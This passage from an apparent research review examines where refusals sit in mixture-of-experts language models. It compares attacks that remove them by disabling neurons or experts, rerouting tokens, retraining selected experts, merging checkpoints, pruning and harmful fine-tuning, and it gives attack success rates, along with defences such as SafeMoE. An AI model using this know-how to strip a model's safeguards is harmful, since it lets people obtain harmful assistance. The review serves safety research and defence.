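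The effect on general ability is less clear. Average accuracy fell from 59.4% to 52.8% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and by 2.4 to 4.7 points on four other tests. Wu and colleagues call this limited, but some of their starting scores are implausibly low. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE scored 13.0% on WinoGrande both before and after the change, although guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, and te Lintelo and colleagues measured 76.2% for the same unaltered model. The low score probably reflects answers in the wrong format, and with a starting score that low, the test cannot show whether the change made the model worse. Phi-3.5-MoE's ARC score, which started at a more believable 63.9%, fell to 43.1%.

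Wu and colleagues disabled 2.4% of the expert neurons in gpt-oss-20b, which is more than 50,000 of about 2.2 million (24 layers of 32 experts, with 2,880 neurons per expert). These neurons are spread throughout the model. When the researchers altered only the first half of the layers, the average ASR reached 40.8%. When they altered all the layers but looked for neurons in only a third as many experts, it reached 37.0%. Refusals in these models therefore depend on a small fraction of the neurons in many experts.

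The neurons seem to stay in place after further training. Wu and colleagues located them in gpt-oss-20b and, without a new search, disabled the same ones in another developer's Italian-language version of the model. The ASR rose from 0.0% to 82.4%. The transfer was weaker in a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the ASR rose from 6.1% to 32.3%.

### Shared experts and busy experts

Four of the eight models in *GateBreaker* have shared experts. Wu and colleagues disabled the chosen neurons in the routed and shared experts separately, then together.

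| Model | Shared experts per layer | ASR, shared experts only | ASR, routed experts only | ASR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 | 42% | 13% | 58% |
| OpenPangu-Pro-MoE | 4 | 50% | 25% | 73% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 1 | 40% | 68% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 2 | 14% | 49% | 54% |

In the Qwen and Pangu models, the shared experts mattered more for refusals than the routed experts, although each layer has only four shared experts and 60 or more routed ones. Refusals in these models therefore rely heavily on experts that work like a dense layer, and an attacker who disabled only routed experts would miss much of what produces them. In the DeepSeek and Hunyuan models, the routed experts mattered more. So nobody can tell from the architecture alone where refusals lie, even among models with the same broad design.

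Wu and colleagues also looked for a dedicated safety expert, one that runs only on harmful requests. They counted how often each expert in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-MoE ran on harmful and harmless prompts. The experts that ran often on harmful prompts also ran often on harmless ones. This makes sense because developers train routers to spread work across experts, and a harmful request can differ from a harmless one by a single word. Wu and colleagues concluded that a dedicated safety expert may not exist and called safety "a distributed function".

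They then removed whole experts one at a time. The ASR rose quickly when they started with the experts that harmful prompts used most. When they started with the least used, it barely changed or fell, possibly because the router then sent more tokens to the most used experts. With 14 experts removed per layer, the models produced nonsense, especially when the most used had been removed first.

An appendix to the same paper extends the test to all eight models and concludes nearly the opposite, that safety is localized in specific, heavily used experts. Both conclusions fit the data if heavily used experts matter for refusing because they matter for nearly everything. The detailed results suggest this. Mixtral's ASR was 56.9% after the smallest removal and 21.7% after one twice as large, but it should have risen if the larger removal simply stripped away more of a safeguard. More likely, the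 larger removal left the model too damaged to give coherent harmful answers.

### The signal from a single expert

Disabling a part shows whether refusals depend on it. Marbut and colleagues asked the related question of how much of the refusal direction can be recovered from the experts. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and the small open model OLMoE, each with no system prompt, then with a short one telling it to refuse harmful requests, and then with a longer one containing safety guidelines.

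They first measured the refusal direction in the output of a whole layer and subtracted it from the model's activations. This gave ASRs of 66% to 94% across the nine combinations of model and system prompt. They then repeated the test with a direction measured from the output of one expert. In one version, the search could choose among experts in different layers. In the other, it had to use the layer and token position that had worked best for the whole-layer direction. Averaged over the three system prompts, the results were:

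| Model | ASR, unaltered | ASR, whole-layer direction | Share of whole-layer ASR recovered by one expert, free location | Share recovered by one expert, same location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3% | 81% | 75% | 46% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20% | 82% | 72% | 20% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 50% | 92% | 89% | 97% |

On average, a single expert's signal recovered 78% of the whole-layer attack success rate when its location could be chosen freely, and 54% when it was restricted to the same location as the whole-layer signal. OLMoE inflates both averages because the unaltered model already gave harmful answers to half the requests. Without OLMoE, the averages are 74% and 33%.

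The gap between the whole layer and its experts exists because a layer's output also includes what attention adds and everything carried forward from earlier layers. If the experts in a layer recover only part of the effect, some of the refusal signal is bypassing them. System prompts seem to strengthen the signal that bypasses the experts. At the same location, the expert-based directions recovered an average of 76% of the effect with no system prompt and 46% with one. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts hold refusals learned in training, while attention responds to the instructions in the prompt, but they did not test attention separately.

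In the experiment behind the 78%, Marbut and colleagues measured an expert's direction by making the expert process every token, including tokens it would never normally see. They then subtracted that direction from the layer's output with the expert still in place. The result doesn't show that one expert is responsible for most of a model's refusals. Several experts in a layer could carry much the same signal, since they all receive the same vector for a given token. Subtracting the direction of any one of them might then suppress refusals, while disabling that expert would have little effect.

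Marbut and colleagues also tested whether they could use routing to choose experts. They flagged the experts whose use differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, then compared directions from these with directions from randomly chosen unflagged experts on 25 harmful requests. The flagged experts did better in gpt-oss-20b, with an average ASR of 32% against 12% with no system prompt. They had no reliable advantage in Mixtral or OLMoE, and the random experts did better in Mixtral with the short system prompt, at 21% against 4%. The search with a free location drew only on flagged experts, but its 78% can't be credited to the flagging, except perhaps in gpt-oss-20b.

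Even in that model, routing was a poor guide to where the signal was. Under the three system prompts, the expert whose direction was most similar to the whole layer's ranked 56th, 92nd and 288th of 768 by difference in use. The router also spreads probability almost evenly across experts. The four it chooses out of 32 hold about 15% of the total on average, compared with 12.5% under an even split. An expert can therefore rank first for a token by a very small margin, so counting only first places makes the routing look much more specialized than it is.

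Many of the altered models' answers were useless. When Marbut and colleagues used one expert's direction at the same location in gpt-oss-20b, the model refused only 3% of harmful requests, but it gave substantive answers to 38% and incoherent or irrelevant ones to the other 59%. They ran no benchmarks of general ability. They also made gpt-oss-20b skip its usual reasoning before answering. This may matter a good deal, because Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that this model's reasoning can change whether it refuses. A direction that suppresses refusals when the model answers immediately might work less well when it reasons first.

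### Concentrated in neurons and directions

The evidence that refusal is concentrated is strongest for neurons. A few per cent of them account for most refusals in eight MoE models, while random neurons in the same experts do not. But refusal is also concentrated in dense models. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that disabling 0.1% of feed-forward activations in eight dense models cut refusal rates by more than half in most of them, and from 86% to 18% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. (Harmfulness scores rose much less, by an average of 6% in the Llama models, so many of the new answers were probably of little use to an attacker.) Concentration in neurons therefore gives no reason to think that safeguards are easier to strip from an MoE model.

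As in dense models, refusals in MoE models follow directions in the activations, but many parts of the model contribute to those directions. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* breaks down the effect of its edit to the 320-billion-parameter model. Editing only the routed experts removed about 15% of refusals, editing only attention removed 4%, and editing only the remaining feed-forward weights removed 2%. Editing all three together removed 78%, nearly four times the sum of the separate effects. Presumably any unedited part can still write enough of the refusal direction for later layers to act on.

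The claim that a few whole experts control a model's refusals has the weakest evidence, though it would make modularity most useful to an attacker if true. Disabling a dozen or fewer experts left most refusals of harmful requests in place, and in some models hundreds had to be disabled to remove most refusals. The one striking result with ten experts concerned a stock reply to sensitive questions, and no study has compared the experts it chose with others that run equally often. Some experts probably do contribute more to refusals than others. But the neurons that matter most are scattered across many experts, including shared ones, so an attacker who wants to disable those neurons has to search inside the experts, much as in a dense layer.

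## Changing which experts are used

Disabling an expert also changes a model's routing, because the router normally replaces it with the expert that has the next-highest score. Dahlke and colleagues prevented this substitution in DeepSeek-R1 by leaving the places of their ten disabled experts empty. In most other experiments, the router substitutes another expert, so the results combine the effects of removing one expert and adding another. Some researchers have targeted routing itself. If refusals depend on harmful requests reaching certain experts, someone could avoid refusals by routing those requests to other experts, without changing any weights.

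### What the router controls

Overriding the router changes which routed experts process a token and how much each contributes, but not what an expert would compute from a given vector. Every token still passes through attention and the shared experts, and the override doesn't directly affect the part of the refusal signal that Marbut and colleagues found to bypass the routed experts. It also can't add knowledge that the model never learned.

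Only someone who runs the model can override the router and set the routing exactly, because the router's scores exist only on the machine that runs the model. The router scores vectors that the model computes from the text, so a prompt can influence the routing but not control it exactly. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) mentions attacks that use prompts alone to steer a model towards experts with weaker safety behaviour.

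### Raising and lowering safety

*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) presents SteerMoE, a method that forces some experts to run and keeps others from running. It selects experts that a model uses more in refusals than in harmful answers, or the reverse. Across six MoE models, the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 rated safe rose by up to 20% or fell by up to 41%, depending on which experts the method promoted or suppressed. A company hosting an open-weight model could therefore use SteerMoE to make the model safer, and anyone with a copy could use it to make the model less safe.

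The 41% drop was the largest, and the effect was often much smaller. In one test, Fayyaz and colleagues gave four models 50 harmful requests. They tried the routing change, a jailbreak prompt that asks the model to play an amoral character, and the two together.

| Model | Experts forced on or off | Safe responses, unaltered | Routing change alone | Jailbreak alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
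| gpt-oss-120b | 100 of 4,608 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 485 of 6,144 | 98% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 55 of 512 | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| OLMoE | 135 of 1,024 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 36% |

The routing change alone left most refusals in place in all four models. In gpt-oss-120b, neither the routing change nor the attack prompt did much by itself, but together they removed every safe response. The routing change seems to weaken that model's refusals enough for the prompt to break them. In Qwen3, the routing change added nothing because the prompt was already enough to break refusals.

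Fayyaz and colleagues checked for damage by having another model rate the fluency of answers to harmless prompts, and found little change. This is a lenient test, because a fluent answer can be wrong. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied SteerMoE to five models and found that average accuracy on a 513-question sample of MMLU fell from 69.9% to 59.0%.

### One lasting change or a new search for each question

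*Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that interfering with five routers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised its attack success rate from 15% to 79%, while random interference with five routers raised it only to 24%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had the largest increase of the four models tested. The equivalent change raised the rate from 40% to 68% in Mixtral, from 0% to 34% in OLMoE and from 7% to 37% in Qwen1.5-MoE.

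These figures come from one fixed change per model, applied to every question. Someone has to search for such a change only once and can then reuse or share it. It also partly carries over to new questions. A change that Jiang and colleagues found with a different question set still gave DeepSeek-V2-Lite an ASR of 69%. But a fixed change affects harmless requests too. The model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 56% to 34%, although its scores on general questions barely changed.

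Jiang and colleagues also searched for a separate routing change for each question, which raised the average ASR across the four models to 90%. The search could restart several times if a judge model rated the answer harmless, so part of that figure reflects repeated attempts. Even a simpler search, which reached 49%, took 1.5 to 9 minutes per question on Nvidia A100 processors. That is practical for one question, but someone working through a long project would have to repeat the search for every follow-up, whereas fine-tuning or a direction edit alters a model once. The 90% figure therefore shows that routes to harmful answers exist for most requests, but it is a poor measure of how easily someone could make the model generally compliant.

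### Routing follows the topic

Fayyaz and colleagues concluded that safety is handled as a separate task in routing, with its own small set of experts. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with three probes. Each probe compared the eight most-used experts in a layer, the distribution of routing weights, or both.

The first probe paired the same harmful request with two prewritten continuations, a refusal and a compliant answer. If refusing needed its own route through the model, the two continuations should have used different experts. On average, they shared 7.92 of the top eight experts in gpt-oss-20b, 7.84 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 7.18 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Refusals of two different requests shared fewer, between 5.34 and 6.71.

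For the second probe, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction that made the model refuse harmless coding and translation tasks. Refused coding tasks shared 7.04 of their top eight experts with the same tasks when the model answered them, and refused translation tasks shared 7.68. Refused coding and refused translation tasks shared only 2.93 with each other, so the choice of experts depended far more on the type of task than on whether the model refused it.

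The third probe paired harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topic. The routing of these pairs differed by 0.10 on a standard measure of divergence, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs. This is the weakest of the three results, because changing the intent moved the routing more than two fifths as far as changing the topic did, and some rewrites changed more than intent. One turned a question about breaking up a marriage into one about courting a girl. Siddiky and colleagues offer some independent support. In each of their five models, four to seven of the ten experts used most on harmful prompts were also among the ten used most on harmless prompts.

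These averages rule out the possibility that harmful requests go through a mostly different set of experts, but a few important experts could still differ without changing the averages much. An overlap of 7.18 out of 8 in Qwen3 means that 0.82 experts per layer differ, or about 39 across its 48 layers. The same calculation gives about two for gpt-oss-20b. The probes are therefore compatible with a small number of experts mattering more for refusal, as *SAFEX* found, but much harder to reconcile with a separate safety network.

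They also suggest another reading of the DeepSeek-R1 result. Dahlke and colleagues found that the refused questions formed a clearly separate cluster in the model's routing, but that cluster consisted of questions about places and events in China. Topic and refusal coincided, so the ten experts may partly have been experts on the topic. They can't have been only that, because disabling them also ended the refusal of a question about what had happened at the Berlin Wall the day before. (The new answer described the fall of the Wall in 1989. It counted as a lost refusal, though it didn't answer the question.)

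If routing mostly follows topic, the experts that process a subject must also produce most of the refusals about it. Steering a chemistry question away from the experts that help refuse it may then also bypass the experts that are best at chemistry.

### Harmful answers that are no use

An expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends it during training. If someone forces it to process other tokens, it still produces a vector, but nothing in its training made that vector useful. In the four-expert toy layer described earlier, the router's scores ranked expert C as least suitable. If someone forces C to run alongside B with equal weight, C supplies half the layer's output, and the later layers build on the result. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a rerouted model was asked for a weapons guide and explained how to make a flour bomb.

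Suppressing an expert disrupts a model less than forcing one to run, because the router can still select the best of the remaining experts. Fayyaz and colleagues found that forcing experts on in Qwen3 reduced fluency much sooner than switching them off did.

This kind of damage may not show up in a raw ASR, because a safety classifier may label a vague or garbled answer harmful. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted successes in three ways. The raw rate includes every response a classifier marked harmful. The valid rate excludes empty, repetitive and garbled text, and the strict rate also requires a second model to score the answer at least 4 out of 5 for relevance and detail. They compared their method, RASET, with two routing methods and GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to the prompt. The figures are averages over five MoE models.

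| Method | What changes | Raw ASR | Valid ASR | Strict ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerMoE | routing | 47.1% | 26.6% | 12.9% |
| *SAFEX* | routing | 28.9% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| GCG | prompt | 12.5% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| RASET | weights in selected experts | 78.6% | 74.0% | 50.5% |

Nearly three quarters of SteerMoE's apparent successes failed the strict test. Misrouting is a plausible cause, but it can't be the only one, because GCG doesn't modify the router and an even larger share of its apparent successes failed. Zhang and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves with default settings, which may have understated how well those methods work.

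The strict measure seems to be the right one. Three of the researchers labelled 150 responses by hand, and the strict measure matched their majority verdict on 94.7% of them. Llama Guard 4, used alone, matched it on 78% and wrongly counted 30 of the 150 as successful attacks. The labellers had also designed the measure, so a check by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

Raw rates are hard to compare even when the method and model are the same. For SteerMoE on OLMoE, Fayyaz and colleagues found 12% of responses unsafe, Jiang and colleagues reported an ASR of 14%, and Zhang and colleagues reported a raw ASR of 64.5%. The three groups used different requests and judges. Zhang and colleagues' strict figure, 23.5%, is much closer to the other two. A raw ASR of 60% or 70% from a routing attack is therefore weak evidence that the model can now help someone with harmful aims, unless the study also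 checked the quality of the answers.

### Small changes that leave answers intact

Routing changes don't always spoil a model's output. Siddiky and colleagues suppressed small sets of experts in five models and sorted the responses to 100 harmful prompts by hand into refusals, substantive answers and degraded text. They found no degraded text at all. These are the largest reductions they achieved in each model:

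| Model | Experts suppressed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 21 of 1,024 | 34 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 35 of 1,728 | 82 | 59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 of 6,144 | 94 | 74 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 31 of 1,440 | 94 | 82 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5 of 256 | 58 | 49 |

The four models that initially refused most of the prompts kept most of their refusals. OLMoE lost nearly three quarters of its refusals, but it had originally refused only 34 prompts. Suppressing more experts didn't reliably remove more refusals, and in Mixtral the effect shrank after the first five.

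Siddiky and colleagues used better controls than most experiments on whole experts. They compared their chosen experts with random sets of the same size, and separately with random sets that handled roughly the same share of the routing. In DeepSeek-MoE, the chosen experts accounted for 23 lost refusals, compared with about five for random experts with a similar share of the routing. They never matched size and share at the same time, but heavy use alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

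Siddiky and colleagues' results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' if the damage grows with the share of experts altered. Suppressing 1% or 2% of a model's experts leaves its answers coherent and most of its refusals intact, while SteerMoE altered about 8% of the experts in Qwen3 and lowered its MMLU score by ten points. The two studies also set different standards. Siddiky and colleagues looked at no more than 200 tokens of each response and ran no benchmarks, so an answer they counted as substantive might still have failed a test of detail.

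### Leaving the routing alone

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their probes that if the experts that store knowledge of a subject also help refuse requests about it, an attacker does better to keep the routing and change those experts. They retrained between 0.12% and 0.95% of each model's parameters, all within five to eight selected experts, and left the router's weights unchanged. The strict ASR averaged 50.5%, compared with 12.9% for SteerMoE, the best of the earlier methods they tested. It ranged from 29.5% in Phi-3.5-MoE to 71.5% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Average accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell from 69.9% to 62.4%, a smaller drop than SteerMoE caused.

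In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, retraining the selected experts gave a strict ASR of 61.5%, compared with 8.2% for the same number of random experts. Retraining every expert raised the ASR slightly further, to 68.5%, but took 51 hours instead of two and a half and left the model with an MMLU score of 15%, worse than guessing. Oddly, retraining random experts hurt MMLU more than retraining the selected ones did, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

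## Replacing and retraining experts

Zhang and colleagues retrained experts in place. Someone could also overwrite an expert with the matching block of weights from another model of the same shape, without any training. Whether the altered model still works depends on how similar the two models are.

### Why experts rarely fit other models

Suppose someone swaps experts B and D in the four-expert toy layer but leaves the router unchanged. B's weight of 0.73 now applies to D's output, and the layer produces about (3.19, 0.08) instead of (1.81, 1.92). Swapping the router's scores for B and D as well restores the original output exactly. An expert's number therefore only matches it to a score from its own router, and nothing makes expert 17 serve the same purpose in two models trained separately from scratch.

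Separately trained models also encode information differently. An expert's first matrix responds to particular directions in the token's vector, and the same direction may carry unrelated information in another model. Each expert also learned to work with its own neighbours.

Even experts from the same model are poor substitutes for one another. *REAP the Experts* (2025) tested two methods that shrink a model by merging some of its experts. At 25% compression, one model's average score on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 72.1% to 66.0% with one method and 61.8% with the other.

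Experts are much easier to swap between related checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that share an ancestor. If developers train two copies of a trained model further for different purposes, both copies mostly keep the original numbering of the experts and the meaning of the directions. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its chat model V3-0324 both descend from DeepSeek-V3.

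### DeepSeek's experts in a new body

Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, combined R1 and V3-0324 without any training. They work at TNG, the German consulting firm whose researchers also ran the ten-expert experiment on R1. Each weight in a combined model is a weighted average of the two parents' weights:

$$W=(1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{V3-0324}}+\lambda\,W_{\text{R1}}$$

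The weight comes entirely from V3-0324 at λ = 0 and entirely from R1 at λ = 1. Klagges and colleagues tried many values of λ, sometimes mixing all the weights and sometimes only the routed experts. To their surprise, none of the models was broken.

Klagges and colleagues released one of the extreme cases as DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera. Its routed experts all come from R1, and its attention, shared experts and routers come from V3-0324. The routers therefore choose among experts they were not trained with. The Chimera wrote about 40% fewer tokens than R1, and they judged it about as capable.

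Later tests were less flattering. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera* page, which reproduces TNG's description of a successor model, lists these scores:

| Test | V3-0324 | R1T-Chimera | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 59.4 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 49.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.4 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 44.9 | 48.4 | 52.0 |

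Exchanging experts worked, but with some loss of performance. The Chimera matched R1 in science, but on the newer maths test it gained less than half of R1's advantage over V3-0324.

The Chimera also took more from R1 than "only the routed experts" suggests. DeepSeek-V3 models have 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and run 8 of 256 routed experts per layer. The routed experts must therefore hold about 654 billion parameters, so about 97% of the Chimera's parameters come from R1, though only a little over half of those active for any one token do. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether someone could change a behaviour by exchanging a handful of experts.

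As the share of R1 rose, reasoning scores mostly improved smoothly, but the use of a marker that R1 writes between its reasoning and its answer changed abruptly. The mixed models usually omitted this marker until R1's share reached about 50.4%, and then usually wrote it. The switch occurred at about the same point when Klagges and colleagues mixed only the routed experts. Models learn both this habit and refusal in post-training, so refusals might also survive a good deal of mixing and then disappear suddenly. TNG acknowledges, however, that the released Chimera handled its reasoning markers inconsistently, a fault it corrected in the successor.

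### Did the merged models refuse less?

Klagges and colleagues did not measure refusals. The nearest evidence comes from SpeechMap, an open research project that tracks how models respond to requests for help with controversial speech. In its data, DeepSeek's models respond differently from one another. For example, China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that V3-0324 was more evasive on sensitive questions than the original V3.

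TNG's successor model, R1T2, has a third parent, an updated R1 called R1-0528. Its Hugging Face page cites SpeechMap's finding that R1T2 is "significantly more reserved than R1T, but not as much as R1-0528". A merged model can apparently inherit some of a parent's reluctance to answer. But TNG also changed the recipe, so the comparison doesn't show which weights carried the reluctance. Declining to write political satire is also different from declining to help with a weapon, and a merge could affect one without the other.

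People used these models widely without such measurements. According to TNG's *AI Research*, R1T2 was among the 20 most popular models in August 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. For safety guidance, TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025) page refers users to guidelines that Microsoft wrote for its own R1-based model.

Exchanging experts to remove refusals requires a related checkpoint that refuses less, and someone who has one can usually just run it instead. Exchange would make sense only if that checkpoint were worse in some other way. A person who assembles a model from other people's parts may also lose its safeguards unintentionally. *MOEVIL*, by Kim, Na and colleagues, describes how a tampered expert from a third party can compromise the safety of a combined model.

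### Smaller and faster models

Developers and users also remove experts for reasons unrelated to safety. Pruning permanently deletes some experts to save memory. If the person pruning a model deletes experts that contribute little on ordinary text, they could remove one that matters mainly for refusals.

Little has been published on how pruning affects safeguards. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports that scores on three tests of bias, truthfulness and moral reasoning stayed broadly stable as its method removed more of a model, and notes that most earlier pruning research had no such tests. None of the three tests measures refusals. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) cites a workshop paper by Szentmiklossy and colleagues (2026) as finding that compressing MoE models degrades safety.

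*SafeStart* examines a milder change, in which all the experts stay in the file but fewer run for each token. This makes a model faster, and earlier research had recommended running about two thirds of the usual number. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gave seven models 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak prompt that forbids apologies and disclaimers.

| Model | Rescales routing weights | ASR, all usual experts | ASR, about two thirds |
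|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | no | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| OLMoE | no | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | yes | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | yes | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Moonlight-16B | yes | 86.9% | 81.6% |

The ASR rose significantly in the first three models, while accuracy on MMLU fell by less than two points. Without the jailbreak prompt, the ASR rose by at most 3.4 points in any of the seven models. Two people checked Qwen1.5-MoE's responses by hand and, counting only clearly harmful answers, put its increase at 13.6 points instead of 18.4. Running fewer experts therefore weakens refusals in some models but does not come close to removing them.

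The second column points to a cause. In the toy layer, softmax over all four scores gave B and D weights of 0.61 and 0.22. If D doesn't run, some models rescale B's weight to 1, while others leave it at 0.61, so the experts contribute less to the layer's output than they did in training. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reproduced this loss of weight with every expert still running, and the ASR rose in all three affected models. When they removed experts but restored the lost weight, the ASR rose only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two models, refusals weakened because the experts as a group contributed less, which could happen without any particular expert being safety-critical.

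In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that turned harmful already differed from the original at the first token. When the three models used all their usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then fewer after that, the change in ASR shrank to between −0.6 and +1.3 points. A company that hosts a model can protect its refusals this way and keep most of the speed gained from using fewer experts.

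### Fine-tuning whole MoE models

In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning affects refusals and routing, and proposed a defence called SafeMoE. They first fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 ordinary dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. The share of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 62% in OLMoE, from 3% to 49% in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 0% to 70% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

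They then trained five larger models on 500 harmful examples alone, with and without their defence. For these models, they measured accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU.

| Model | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, fine-tuned | Unsafe, with SafeMoE | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 79.6% |
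| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% | 89.6% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% | 90.4% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% | 78.9% | 66.5% | 78.4% |

Fine-tuning removed most refusals in every model without anyone having to find the experts responsible. The loss in general ability ranged from half a point in Qwen3 to more than twelve points in Mixtral. Llama Guard 4 was the only judge of whether responses were unsafe. It had wrongly counted many answers as successful attacks in Zhang and colleagues' check, so some of the unsafe responses may have been of little use. This is less of a concern for Qwen3, which kept nearly all its accuracy.

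Kim and colleagues also measured how far the routing of harmful requests moved during training, which they call safety routing drift. If the router originally gives expert *i* a probability $p_i$, and after fine-tuning gives it $q_i$, the drift is

$$d=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The drift is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. For example, suppose fine-tuning lowers B's score in the toy layer from 2.0 to 1.0. B's probability falls from 0.61 to 0.36, the others rise, and the drift is about 0.12. But B and D still have the two highest scores, so the same two experts run, but in different proportions. So a rise in drift doesn't by itself mean that harmful requests have stopped reaching the experts that used to process them.

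In the three small models, drift and the share of unsafe responses rose together as training went on. Both also rose, though less, when Kim and colleagues trained the models on 5,500 ordinary instructions with no harmful examples. They concluded that fine-tuning makes models less safe by steering harmful requests away from safety-critical experts.

### Cause or by-product

The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion, because nearly everything fine-tuning changes will change more as training continues. If training alters how early layers represent a harmful request, routers in later layers will score their experts differently even if the routers' own weights stay the same. Drift could then result from changes elsewhere that also remove refusals. This explanation fits Kim and colleagues' finding that drift was greatest in OLMoE's upper layers, where changes from all the layers below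 accumulate.

A better argument for a causal role is that SafeMoE penalises drift in the routers' scores and keeps most refusals intact, even when Kim and colleagues let training change all of OLMoE's weights, including those of any safety-critical experts. Unsafe responses reached 58% without the penalty and 2% with it. But to keep the scores close to their original values, training also has to keep the vectors that reach the routers fairly similar, and those vectors carry the refusal direction. The penalty might work mainly by preserving that signal.

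Experiments that change routing without training avoid this problem and suggest that routing has some effect. Fayyaz and colleagues made models both safer and less safe this way, but in four models their changes alone left most refusals in place, whereas fine-tuning removed most of them. Zhang and colleagues also got detailed harmful answers by retraining selected experts while keeping the routers' weights fixed. Dense models, which have no routers, also lose their refusals when fine-tuned. Drift probably contributes to the loss of refusals in MoE models but is unlikely to be the main cause.

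A direct test would be to run the fine-tuned model with the original model's routing. If refusals returned, routing drift would have caused their loss. If the model still complied with harmful requests, the changes that mattered most would be in the experts, the attention weights or the vectors passing between them.

### A defence for whoever runs the training

SafeMoE can be useful whichever explanation is right. Before fine-tuning, it records how the original model routes 100 harmful requests. Training then proceeds as usual on the customer's examples, with occasional extra steps that push the routing of those requests back towards the original pattern. This added about 2% to the training time and barely affected how well the models learned their new tasks.

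SafeMoE also did better than four defences designed for dense models. On the summarising task, adding safe examples to the training data left 46% of OLMoE's responses unsafe and 25% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, compared with 5% and 1% under SafeMoE. SafeMoE's weakest result was for OLMoE on a database-query task, where 17% of responses remained unsafe.

Kim and colleagues designed SafeMoE for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, but the company runs the training and keeps the resulting weights, so the customer can't switch the penalty off. When a developer publishes its weights, anyone can fine-tune them without the penalty, because it exists only in the training program. Any protection against this would have to be in the weights before release. SafeMoE could still help people who fine-tune an open-weight model for ordinary purposes and want to keep its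 refusals.

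## Is removal cheaper than in dense models?

Fine-tuning strips refusals from both dense and MoE models, but it is unclear which kind takes less effort. No published study appears to have tested this by deliberately removing refusals from dense and MoE models that were otherwise alike. Young (2025) compared four editing tools across 16 models, none of them MoE. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested newer models with stricter controls, but those models were also dense. A few partial comparisons exist, but their results conflict.

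### What a fair test would need

Young (2026) tested whether refusals are harder to remove from newer models than from older ones, using a design that would suit a comparison of architectures. The study covered five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. Every model got the same prompts, a nominal budget of 100 attempts, and the same cap on how far an edit could shift the probabilities for the first token of a reply. A single automated judge counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that were not used to make the edits.

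Even with these controls, the result depended on the model pair and the editing method. After direction edits, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. After another kind of edit, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. In the Gemma pair, the increase after direction edits came from one collection of prompts about malicious code and reversed on the public test sets. Comparing one dense model with one MoE model under a single attack could be just as misleading.

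A fair test would also need models with the same pretraining data and safety training. *TamperBench* (2026) measures harmfulness and remaining usefulness in 21 models after tampering. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models were generally less harmful after an attack than versions without post-training. In the Llama 3 family, they were usually more harmful, most clearly in the smallest model. If post-training can shift the result either way within a family, a gap between two models with different training is weak evidence about the effect of their architecture.

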